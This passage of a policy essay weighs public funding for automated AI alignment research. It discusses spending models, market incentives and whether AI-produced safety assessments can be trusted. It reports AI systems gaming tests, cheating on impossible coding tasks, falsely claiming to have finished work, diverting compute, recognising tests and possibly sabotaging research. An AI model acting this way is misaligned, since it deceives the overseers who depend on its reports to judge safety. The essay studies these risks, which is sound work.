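and the best share of GDP to spend each year is then about

WTP − 1/(ξ × *T*).

The product in the first formula is roughly the benefit, in dollars, from the first dollar spent. With the baseline values it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The second formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP a year. Jones warns that the approximation breaks down for a number this large. The table compares this estimate with the model's exact results.

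| Change from the baseline | Approximate share of GDP | Exact share of GDP | Removable risk removed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15.8% | 67% |
| ξ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 10% | 7.2% | 15% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 48% | 12.5% | 87% |
| φ = 0.2 | 4% | 5.9% | 33% |
| φ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| δ₀ = 0.5% | 10% | 8.3% | 44% |

The approximation is usually too high because it ignores two reasons to stop spending: each further dollar removes less risk, and losing a dollar hurts people more as their consumption falls. It also understates how effective a little spending is, which is why it is too low when φ is 0.2.

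Because the right values are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a baseline risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

### Automation as more effective spending

Jones's model has no term for AI labour, so we treat automation as a rise in ξ. This is a natural choice because ξ measures how much safety society gets for its money.

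Suppose ξ is only 0.1 with human researchers alone, because there are too few of them to use a large budget well. Then the first dollar brings 60 cents of benefit (ξ × *T* × WTP = 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6), so the best amount to spend is nothing, even though the danger is real and people value their lives highly. If AI labour raises ξ to 0.5, the first dollar brings about $3 of benefit, and the best share of GDP to spend rises from zero to 15.8% in the exact solution. Governments should start spending heavily only once ξ passes about 0.15.

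This form of the argument explains why someone might have opposed a large public programme in 2020 and support one now without having changed their mind about the danger. It requires only that AI make a large budget useful, not that AI be better than human researchers.

How far automation could raise ξ depends on how much of the work still needs human judgement. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old pace, research can speed up at most fivefold. A fivefold gain in what each dollar achieves would raise ξ from 0.1 to about 0.4, well past the threshold. But AI that works quickly may still be expensive to run, so the gain per dollar may be smaller than the gain in speed.

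The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if a country spent an entire year's output on removing it. Jones used 0.5 as a baseline and let the value range from 0 to 0.99 in his simulations. The starting value of 0.1 here is also hypothetical. The model shows that a plausible change in ξ could reverse the best policy, but it can't establish that automation has caused such a change.

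### What happens if the research is untrustworthy

Automation could also change φ, the share of the risk that spending can ever remove. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage it, because its errors may be harder to spot than human ones. If researchers can't find some of these errors, paying for more of the same research won't remove the risk those errors cause.

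Suppose this reduces φ fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1. WTP falls from 0.6 to 0.12, because there is much less risk for the money to remove. Even with ξ at 0.5, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6, and the best amount to spend is again zero. The fivefold fall in φ exactly cancels the fivefold rise in ξ. A government that looked only at how many experiments its money bought would miss this.

If a smaller loss of trust lowered φ only to 0.2, the optimal spending in Jones's exact solution would still be 5.9% of GDP, though this would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.93%. Public funding can therefore be justified even when much of the research is unreliable, as long as the reliable part addresses a large enough share of the risk.

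The model assumes that spending never increases the risk. But a false assurance of safety could increase it by persuading a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If public money paid for such assurances, it would do harm, and a larger budget might do more harm.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The percentages in Jones's model need correcting. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP. But by his figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 times annual GDP, and this spending would remove two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when it calculates the cost. The March 2025 paper and the August slides both have this problem.

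Counting all ten years of cost removes *T* from the rule, so spending is worthwhile only if ξ × WTP exceeds roughly 1. With the baseline values, the product is 0.3, so the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to zero.

The case for spending holds again if the risk is higher than Jones assumes. His baseline of 1% is deliberately cautious. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates were not limited to the next ten years. At a risk of 5%, WTP is 3, the product is 1.5, and solving the corrected model exactly gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. The two arguments about automation still apply at this level of risk, because cutting either ξ or φ to 0.1 brings optimal spending back to zero.

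So the model supports far more government spending than today's if the risk is around 5% and research is fairly effective. If the risk is around 1%, the value of present lives justifies large sums only when research is extremely effective. Jones shows that placing even a modest value on future generations would strengthen the case. Counting one future generation the size of today's population has the same effect as tripling the value of life, which raises the corrected product at baseline from 0.3 to 0.9, close to the threshold.

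Actual budgets are so small that the exact optimum hardly matters for now. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, straightforward to justify. The Alignment Project, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, is tiny by comparison at £27 million. For budgets of that size, it is more useful to ask whether the next dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. The first few million could do much better than the model's average if they paid for neglected work that is easy to check, or much worse if they were spent setting up projects that never produced anything.

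### Whether cheaper research needs less public money

More effective research doesn't always justify a bigger budget. In Jones's exact results, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to 12.5%, even though the spending then removes 87% of the removable risk rather than 67%. The best budget shrinks because less spending is needed to remove most of that risk. Solving his equation for other values of ξ shows that the best budget is largest when ξ is just below 0.5. With the cost corrected and the risk at 5%, it is largest when ξ is about 0.66.

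Each public dollar is therefore worth more as ξ rises, but the ideal budget grows only up to a point. Someone who expects alignment research to become extremely effective soon could, without contradiction, favour a smaller programme than someone who expects it to become moderately effective.

Cheaper research could also change who needs to pay. If AI labour cut the cost of the earlier $10 million project, which would save each of ten developers $3 million, to $2 million, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone, and a government grant might only replace private money. A more ambitious project with the same benefits might previously have cost $100 million, so nobody should have funded it, since it was worth only $30 million in total. If its cost also fell by four-fifths, to $20 million, it would be worth doing but still far too expensive for any single developer. Public money would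 still be needed, but for more ambitious research.

Companies may not spend their savings on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are evenly matched, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety. Under the same conditions, cheaper computing power therefore makes the outcome more dangerous, because the developers use it mainly to compete. A government would then have more reason to pay for safety research as that research became cheaper.

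Buying more research is not always the best use of a government's influence. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether extra computing power for safety should be taken from customers or from capabilities research. If much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, adding more helps relatively little, while slowing capabilities research gives that progress more time. This applies to some of the work that still depends on people. For example, researchers who need another year to work out what an honesty test should measure would gain more from slower capabilities research than from another thousand agents.

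## The case against treating automated safety work as a public good

A government that funds automated safety research could end up paying for work that companies would have funded anyway, or for results that companies keep to themselves. It could also accidentally speed up the development of dangerous AI. Governments can reduce most of these problems by designing their grants well. But taxpayers have little reason to fund research that already makes AI products more profitable, whatever the terms of the grant.

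### Safer products earn money

An AI system that does what its developer intends is usually a better product, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has made models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. If a company would have done the research anyway, a grant only saves it money.

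Competition can even push companies to spend more on safety than is good for their industry's profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a language model provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice and damage the agency's reputation, and extra safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell.

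Suppose the provider trains on *n* pieces of safety data. Some of this data has little to do with travel agencies, so to each firm it is worth only *n*^ρ pieces of the firm's own data, where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. Each firm aims for a total of *k* and makes up the difference itself:

firm's own safety data = *k* − *n*^ρ,

or nothing if the provider has already reached the target. Safer chatbots lower a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from its competitors. Because part of each firm's gain is its competitors' loss, the firms aim too high from the industry's point of view. Tsoy's equations imply that *k* exceeds the level that would maximise the industry's profit by a factor of

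[(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β)).

Here *m* is the number of firms, γ (gamma) is how similar their products are on a scale from 0 to 1, and β (beta) is how quickly accidents fall as data grows. With ten firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the firms aim for twice the industry's best level. With two firms, they aim for about 15% above it.

Under the first formula, if a government pays the provider to do more safety training, each firm cuts its own training to match, and the chatbots end up exactly as safe as before. Until the firms have stopped adding any training of their own, a subsidy makes the chatbots safer only if it goes to the firms.

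The provider may still do too little, since every firm benefits from its training but the fees bring in only part of that benefit. If the provider can bargain for half of the gain, customers pay by subscription and ρ is 0.5, the provider will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This holds as long as the firms are still adding training of their own. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

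The model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice, which cost the firm money and become steadily rarer with more training data. But it excludes catastrophes by design, and competition does less to prevent those.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it from their assigned work, for example to gaming a test. Market prices partly discourage this. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes the next unit of useful AI work more profitable. An agent that cares at least somewhat about its firm's profit then has a reason to do more of it. But the model also includes the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. Diversion makes this disaster more likely, yet each investor treats its probability as fixed, so investors can invest too much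 in AI capacity.

Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in a personal capacity, also finds that people are not necessarily better off when firms pay for more checks on their agents. If every firm does it, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and agents have more reason to divert capacity again. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can help, but no single investor has enough reason to make it, so the result supports government involvement more than leaving safety to the market.

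The commercially useful part of alignment can also be the wrong part for the public. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester of the version in between, who reported that it tried to satisfy every request. By one commercial measure, doing what the user asks, that version was very well aligned. But when the tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release this version.

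Guest and colleagues therefore want public funders to choose projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much they improve products. Their examples include detecting deception and unusual behaviour, and studying deliberately misaligned models, though some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with the examples. Choosing also gets harder as budgets grow, because once a funder has paid for the best projects, it has to move on to ones that companies might have funded themselves. A programme of a few million dollars can avoid most of this overlap, but one of many billions probably can't.

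This objection is to public funding itself, but it applies only to research with a good commercial return. Companies may eventually profit from research that they would never have started. Solar panels cost roughly $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, partly because governments supported them long before they were competitive. Similarly, a safety technique that is commercially viable in 2030 might still need a grant today.

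### Who gets the money and who gets the findings

Frontier developers own the most capable models and control much of the computing power needed to run them. Nearly all of Hobbhahn's largest proposed grant would pay for running AI agents. If those agents ran on a frontier developer's model, much of the money would go to that developer, whoever had applied for the grant.

The developer might also raise its price. In Tsoy's model, the provider's profit on each customer is a fixed share of what the customer gains from using the AI model. Suppose a frontier model's research is worth $50 million more to a government than research from the next best model. A provider with half the bargaining power would charge $25 million above its costs. More valuable research would therefore cost more, although competition between several good models would reduce this effect.

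Paying a company is not a problem in itself. When a government hires a construction firm to build a road, the firm makes money and the public still gets the road. Similarly, if an outside team rents AI agents and publishes the findings, the developer earns its fee and everyone can use the findings. Hobbhahn's publication requirement would help ensure that they are made public.

This is harder for research that needs a developer's cooperation. Outsiders can't train a frontier model at full scale to test a safety method, and they may not get to study a model before its release. If only three companies can do an experiment, a government that wants it done has to accept terms that one of them will agree to. The company may be happy to publish a result that makes its product look safe but reluctant to publish one that helps its competitors or embarrasses it.

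Some findings also shouldn't be fully public. For example, a method for making models worse at noticing tests could help researchers evaluate them, but it could also teach a careless developer something about building more capable models. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders consider sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, perhaps through national AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The findings would then be club goods, and the frontier developers would probably be among the club's members. Guest and colleagues admit that secrecy makes research harder to scrutinise and build on, and that it will often be the wrong choice. Still, the public can benefit from a restricted finding if developers use it to prevent a disaster.

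Safety grants to developers can also indirectly fund capabilities research. Suppose a company planned to spend $50 million of its own money on safety, and a government then gives it $50 million for safety. The company can use the grant for the research it had planned and move its own $50 million to capabilities research. Its accounts would correctly show that every public dollar went to safety. The government could require the company to maintain its own safety spending, but nobody outside the company knows how much it would have spent without the grant.

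Published research is still as much a public good despite these objections. But they give funders reason to prefer outside teams where those teams can do the work, and to treat money given directly to a frontier developer as partly a subsidy for its other work.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Even money that pays only for safety research can speed up capabilities. Guest and colleagues tentatively expect this to be the most harmful way that alignment work might backfire, though they have not tried to rank the possibilities rigorously.

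The most direct route is revenue. A model that follows instructions better attracts more customers, and the developer can spend the extra income on training its successor. Competitors may respond by increasing their own efforts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products. A better model can also help develop the next one, for example by writing code.

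Alignment research can also produce ideas that help build more powerful systems. Poli and colleagues, who were trying to make models handle longer texts, wrote in 2023 that their work would not have been possible without inspiration from research into how models work internally. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental contributions have a large overall effect, because so many researchers are already trying to make AI more capable.

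Talking about the danger can have the same effect. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe usually also argue that it could become extremely powerful, which may make others want to build it first. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But AI now gets so much attention that one more safety programme would probably add little to it.

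Guest and colleagues recommend that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and that outside experts then try to find fault with the explanation. This might filter out projects that would mainly improve a product. Some spillover would remain, since a method for finding hidden flaws in a model will often help its developer fix ordinary flaws too. A government that funds alignment research has to accept that it will also help capabilities somewhat. That would be a reason not to fund the research at all only if the harm from advancing capabilities usually outweighed the benefit to safety, and Guest and colleagues expect the opposite if funders take precautions.

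### When a little more safety leads to more danger

Safety research can also do harm by making a dangerous system just safe enough to release. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. It arises because the developer bears only part of the losses from a disaster.

Suppose releasing a new model would earn its developer $5 billion and be worth another $5 billion to its users. A disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt. The developer will want to release the model if the risk of disaster is below 10%, but release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 1%.

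| Risk of disaster | Does the developer release the model? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, before any publicly funded research | No | $0 |
| 6%, after research that halves the risk | Yes | $10 billion gain − $60 billion loss = −$50 billion |
| 0.5%, after much better research | Yes | $10 billion gain − $5 billion loss = +$5 billion |

The research halved the risk but left society $50 billion worse off. More research could lower the risk enough that releasing the model no longer leaves society worse off, but nobody knows in advance how much research that would take. Guest and colleagues would let regulators block releases that are too risky for society. Under such a licensing system, regulators would block the model with a 6% risk, and the research would do no harm.

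Better alignment can also help malicious developers, since an AI system that reliably obeys them is more dangerous. Guest and colleagues suggest several measures against this, including keeping malicious groups from accessing large clusters of chips. More research spending can't replace limits on chip access or rules on release, so a government that pays for alignment research but leaves release decisions entirely to developers risks wasting its grant.

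### Subsidised computing power

Governments might prefer to give developers chips rather than cash, since AI labour is mostly computing power. Jensen and colleagues show how this could make AI more dangerous if developers can divide the chips between safety and performance as they choose.

In their model, a developer's performance *p* depends on the computing power it spends on performance, *X*ₚ. Its safety *s* depends on the computing power it spends on safety, *X*ₛ, and on how capable its system is:

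*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* are constants that measure how productive the developer is. α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with computing power (β had a different meaning in Tsoy's model). The important number is θ (theta), which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Putting the first equation into the second gives

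*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) × *X*ₛ^α × *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

If the developer doubles its spending on both, *s* is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Safety rises if θ is below α/β and falls if θ is above it. In the model, *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. The table starts from odds of 9 to 1, with α and β both at 0.5.

| θ | Change in the odds when the developer doubles both kinds of spending | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
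|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.41 | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | × 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 86.4% |
| 3 | × 0.50 | 81.8% |

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. It may be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy an unsafe car, but θ might well be high for an AI system that could deceive its testers.

The effect of subsidising only one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by intensifying the race. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake might keep putting performance first even after its competitors had fallen behind.

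One alternative is to give the money to the most careful developer. In the model, this is reliably better than helping its competitor only if the favoured developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does, and only if nobody but the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two developers are more alike, helping the slightly more careful one often reduces safety, because the other cuts corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, and did not prove them mathematically.

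These results apply to cheap computing power that a developer can use as it likes. A grant that adds only to *X*ₛ always raises *s*, as long as the developer does not respond by moving its own chips from safety to performance. An outside team has no such chips to move. The model therefore counts against general subsidies for AI companies, even those that governments describe as support for safe AI, but much less against grants for safety research elsewhere.

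### Would $100 billion buy good research?

The $100 billion a year that Jones defends would be about $167 million for each person who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. Almost all of the money would have to go to newcomers and AI agents, and some critics would rather have no public funding than see this happen.

Guest and colleagues worry that researchers from neighbouring fields would relabel their existing projects as alignment research. They consider this hard to prevent, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a project mainly helps alignment, and because capabilities research needs the same chips and skills. They think the danger is greatest when a programme hands out a lot of money with a broad or unclear definition of safety. This worries them about vague proposals for a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI safety, although they think a well-run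 version could be extremely beneficial.

The damage could continue after the grants end. If most people in a field do work that only looks relevant, they also review most of the papers and train most of the students. Standards then drift towards what these researchers are good at, and funders who consult experts get advice based on the new standards. The best researchers may know better, but newcomers can't easily tell who they are.

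A funder could pay for more good research and still make it harder to find. If a field produces 200 papers a year and 50 are useful, someone who reads 100 at random will find about 25 useful ones. If public money then expands the field to 10,000 papers a year, of which 200 are useful, the same reader will find about two, even though there are four times as many useful papers. AI agents would make this problem worse, since they can write thousands of plausible papers cheaply.

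Other sciences have grown large on public money without collapsing. Governments fund much of medical research, and patients have benefited even though many projects fail. France employs most of its mathematicians at public expense and has won roughly a fifth of all Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics. Machine learning has also grown enormously, and its leading conferences cope by rejecting most submissions.

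A good filter would solve the problem in the example. If reviewers rejected 95% of the useless papers and kept 90% of the useful ones, 490 useless and 180 useful papers would remain. Someone who read 100 of those would find about 27 useful ones, slightly more than before the expansion, and the field would have many more useful papers in total.

Successful sciences have such filters. A clinical trial eventually shows whether patients live longer, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Psychology had weaker filters, and in the 2010s many of its well-known results failed to replicate. Alignment research has good filters for its crisp tasks but not for its fuzzy ones. Even a valid proof about AI may have little to do with any real AI system.

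So the quality of the checks matters more than whether the money is public. Private funders face the same uncertainty, and there are too few of them to examine every technical detail. Governments have the added disadvantage that the politicians who set the budget usually can't judge the research, so they may rely on whichever experts are most numerous or spread the money around for political reasons. This makes very large and rapid public funding a bad idea for research without a clear test of success. When there is a clear test, the objection is rather weak, and a government could spend quite a lot before it applied.

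### Waiting for cheaper research

The scalability argument can also become an excuse for doing nothing. If AI will soon make alignment research cheap, a government might decide to wait until then to fund it. Guest and colleagues describe a version of this view in a footnote, without attributing it to anyone. It holds that researchers will know more about what dangerous AI systems look like once such systems are closer, and that advanced AI will be able to help with the work. Guest and colleagues reply that safety will need to advance quickly relative to capabilities at some point, even if that point is not now.

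Waiting does have a financial benefit. Suppose the cost of research halves every year, and a government has $100 million to produce results within three years. If $1 million buys one unit of research today, spending everything now buys 100 units. Waiting two years to spend it buys 400 units and still leaves a year to do the work.

But this assumes all the research can be done in the last year. If some of it takes three years, such as training people to judge results or working out what an honesty test should measure, the government could spend $20 million on that now and keep $80 million for later, which would still buy 320 units of cheap research. It would give up only a fifth of the research it could have bought by waiting, and the people who can use the other four-fifths would be ready in time.

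A promise of future research is also easy to break, as the early end of OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. A government could make its promise more credible by setting aside the money now and stating what AI agents must be able to do before it releases the rest. Delaying rules on the release of dangerous models because of the prospect of automated research would be much less safe, since those rules would have to work even if the research failed.

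Cheap automated safety research may arrive only months before the systems it is supposed to make safe. Many governments need about that long to agree on a budget, so public funding could come too late.

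## The case that automated alignment research cannot yet be trusted

A government that paid for automated alignment research early enough would still need to know whether the results were right. Bowkis and colleagues fear that mistaken research could convince even careful people that a dangerous AI system was safe. A scheming agent might also sabotage the work, which would make every problem described here worse, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

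The paper is about research that has failed while everyone believes it has succeeded. It also sets aside the possibility that agents and humans together fail to find a way to align the next system, because everyone would know about that failure and the developer could hold the system back.

### What a safety assessment has to achieve

Bowkis and colleagues want the overall safety assessment at the end of the research to be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the systems with an estimated risk of 1% really are scheming. They also want the estimated risk to be low, since a developer that admits to having no idea and puts the risk at 50% may be well calibrated but can't responsibly deploy anything. Without calibration, a developer may fool itself into putting the risk at 0.1% and deploy the system.

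The new agent will be used for research, so the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge its work on its own successor.

Someone has to judge how much each proxy reveals about real alignment, how the pieces of evidence fit together, and which lines of research deserve more effort. Bowkis and colleagues consider these tasks hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically wrong. At first, people would do most of these tasks, while agents built test environments and ran experiments. Later, the agents would propose new metrics and approaches and write more and more of the assessment, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to any human. People would then read the agents' reports much as a funding body reads reports from its grantees.

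Supervision also gets harder as agents improve. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, which take longer to check. Such agents also have more ways to misbehave, so researchers have more to rule out.

### Errors in single results

An assessment can be wrong because it relies on a false result. Current models make many errors in complex research, including convincing but false mathematical proofs and unfinished work that they present as finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Both figures date from the first half of 2026.

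People can catch many of these errors fairly easily by checking whether a program does what it should. Errors of interpretation are harder to catch. For example, an agent might conclude that a model is honest because it scores well on honesty tests. If the people who trained the agent always accepted that inference, the agent has learned to make it, and reviewers who think like the trainers will accept it too.

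Such errors could spread once agents choose their own metrics. In experiments at Anthropic, agents have so far tried to improve their scores on metrics that people picked. If an agent invents a metric with a subtle flaw, every later study aimed at improving that score will inherit the flaw.

### Why reviewers might miss more of an AI's errors

Human research also contains plenty of errors, but errors in research done by AI may be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons: the AI agents are trained for approval, make unfamiliar mistakes, use arguments that humans can't follow, produce a large volume of research, and are similar to each other.

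Training for approval is the most general of these. An agent rewarded for work that reviewers like learns to avoid the errors they notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. In the invented example below, reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones.

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors made | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle errors made | 20 | 40 |
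| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 | 13 |
| Errors that survive review | 26 | 37 |

The agents make half as many errors as the humans, and reviewers find far fewer, so the agents' work looks much cleaner, but more errors survive review. This result depends on the agents making a larger number of subtle errors than people do. If they made 20 subtle errors, as the humans do, only 19 errors would survive, and their research would be more reliable than human research. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more subtle errors from agents, but they don't measure how many.

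Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who knew to look could fix this in seconds. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent's writing style could also give a test away, and a human reviewer would probably never check for that.

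Some future arguments may be impossible for people to check. The research might rely on new concepts that humans don't understand, or on rules of thumb that an AI has learned from vast amounts of data.

The volume of research makes these problems worse, because reviewers under pressure to keep up with the agents are more likely to miss errors.

Researchers could test how well reviewers catch flaws. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a paper on how such research might fail, proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them it is faulty. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find complicated ones. The post's author now thinks the proposed experiments mostly don't work as written, though similar ones might. Until someone runs a good version, the comparison between human and AI errors is based mainly on argument.

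### How ten good results can mislead

A safety assessment can also be badly wrong even when every result behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Scheming looks very unlikely if the papers are treated as independent. But if they all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

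A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a new model is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. An aligned model always passes the developer's tests, while a misaligned one passes each test with probability 0.2. The model passes ten tests in a row. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model would manage this with probability 0.2¹⁰, and Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence gives

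P(misaligned | ten passes) = (0.5 × 0.2¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.0000001,

which is about one in ten million.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets every misaligned model through. For example, they might all use artificial situations that the model recognises as tests. A misaligned model then passes all ten with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

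and the risk after ten passes is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8%. This is more than 400,000 times the first estimate, although the model has passed exactly the same tests.

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 4.8% |

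After about five tests, more tests of the same kind barely reduce the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. With a thousand extra agents running such tests, the risk would still be 4.8%.

Different tests would help much more. Suppose the developer adds a second set of ten that uses another method and has an independent 5% chance of a shared flaw. A misaligned model can now pass everything only if both sets are flawed or it is extraordinarily lucky, and the risk falls to about 0.25%. But if a flaw in one set makes a flaw in the other 50% likely, the risk falls only to about 2.4%. This seriously qualifies the scalability argument, because money can easily buy more tests but may not buy tests that fail for different reasons.

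AI agents make independence harder to achieve because copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and so probably the same blind spots. Human reviewers share biases too, and studies often use the same methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others don't show up even if a reviewer compares every pair of papers. If you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If several papers assume that models lack some ability, a new model that has it makes all their conclusions doubtful at once.

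Something like this happened in finance before 2008. Models for pricing bundles of mortgages estimated how often borrowers would default together, using data from years when house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the United States, far more borrowers defaulted at the same time than the models had predicted.

Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of which claims depend on which, and attach probabilities to the links. This helps with known connections. For unknown ones, a developer can only choose an allowance, like the 5% in the example.

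A developer could also reduce the amount of evidence people have to read. It might ask an agent to select the few most important papers, but then it has to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a handful of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. The developer would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. But if the original studies shared an error, a faithful summary would contain it too.

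People can guard against overconfidence by discounting AI research for the hidden errors it contains. A million AI papers may then change their minds no more than a few thousand human ones would. The developer who arrives at a 4.8% risk of misalignment has already done this. But 4.8% is still high for a system that could cause a catastrophe, and more research of the same kind won't reduce it. The bootstrapping plan also requires an assessment for each generation. If five generations in a row each carried an independent 4.8% risk, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 22%.

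### Why trial and error is not enough

Scientists often judge badly and still make progress, because later experiments expose their mistakes. Physicists pursued many wrong ideas but arrived at quantum mechanics and general relativity. This correction is less reliable where hypotheses are hard to test, and a field can lose credibility over time as well as gain it. Bowkis and colleagues think that at any given moment most alignment research could be right or most could be wrong, and we might be unable to tell which.

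A developer would discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic only after deployment, from the system's behaviour. By then, the system might already have done irreversible damage.

This isn't yet the usual situation. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since they tend to write down their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways. So developers can still learn from many of the models' failures. If capabilities rise in small steps, developers might also get a warning from a system too weak to do irreversible harm. But that warning would be useful only if stronger systems failed in similar ways. Techniques that work on weak models may also stop working once a system is better than people at the relevant tasks.

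The agents therefore have to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time it matters. Developers can't train them to do this by rewarding answers people approve of, because on these tasks people approve of wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues examine two alternatives, generalisation and scalable oversight.

### Generalisation from easier tasks

Generalisation means training agents on tasks that people can grade and hoping the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, nobody can reliably grade an agent's design for an experiment to reveal whether a model is being honest, but a developer can easily grade the agent's predictions of how models will score on existing honesty tests. An agent that learns to predict these scores well may have learned what makes models honest, which should help it design better experiments.

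If the existing tests measure only whether a model seems honest, the agent will become good at predicting which models seem honest rather than which ones are. The developer also cannot check whether the agent's skill has carried over to designs that nobody can grade, since checking would require grading them.

Some people expect that training AI on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually make it good at everything else. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing, though fuzzy, is easy to supervise. Readers can usually recognise good prose, so developers can train for it directly.

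They are less worried that agents will behave differently once training ends. Developers have promising ways to deal with this, such as continuing to train an agent on the work it does after deployment.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a way to get some evidence about whether an AI will perform well on problems people can't grade. Suppose people can grade answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be a reason to expect good results on level 3. The evidence is weaker if human judgement starts to go systematically wrong at level 3, because the AI has never faced that kind of change.

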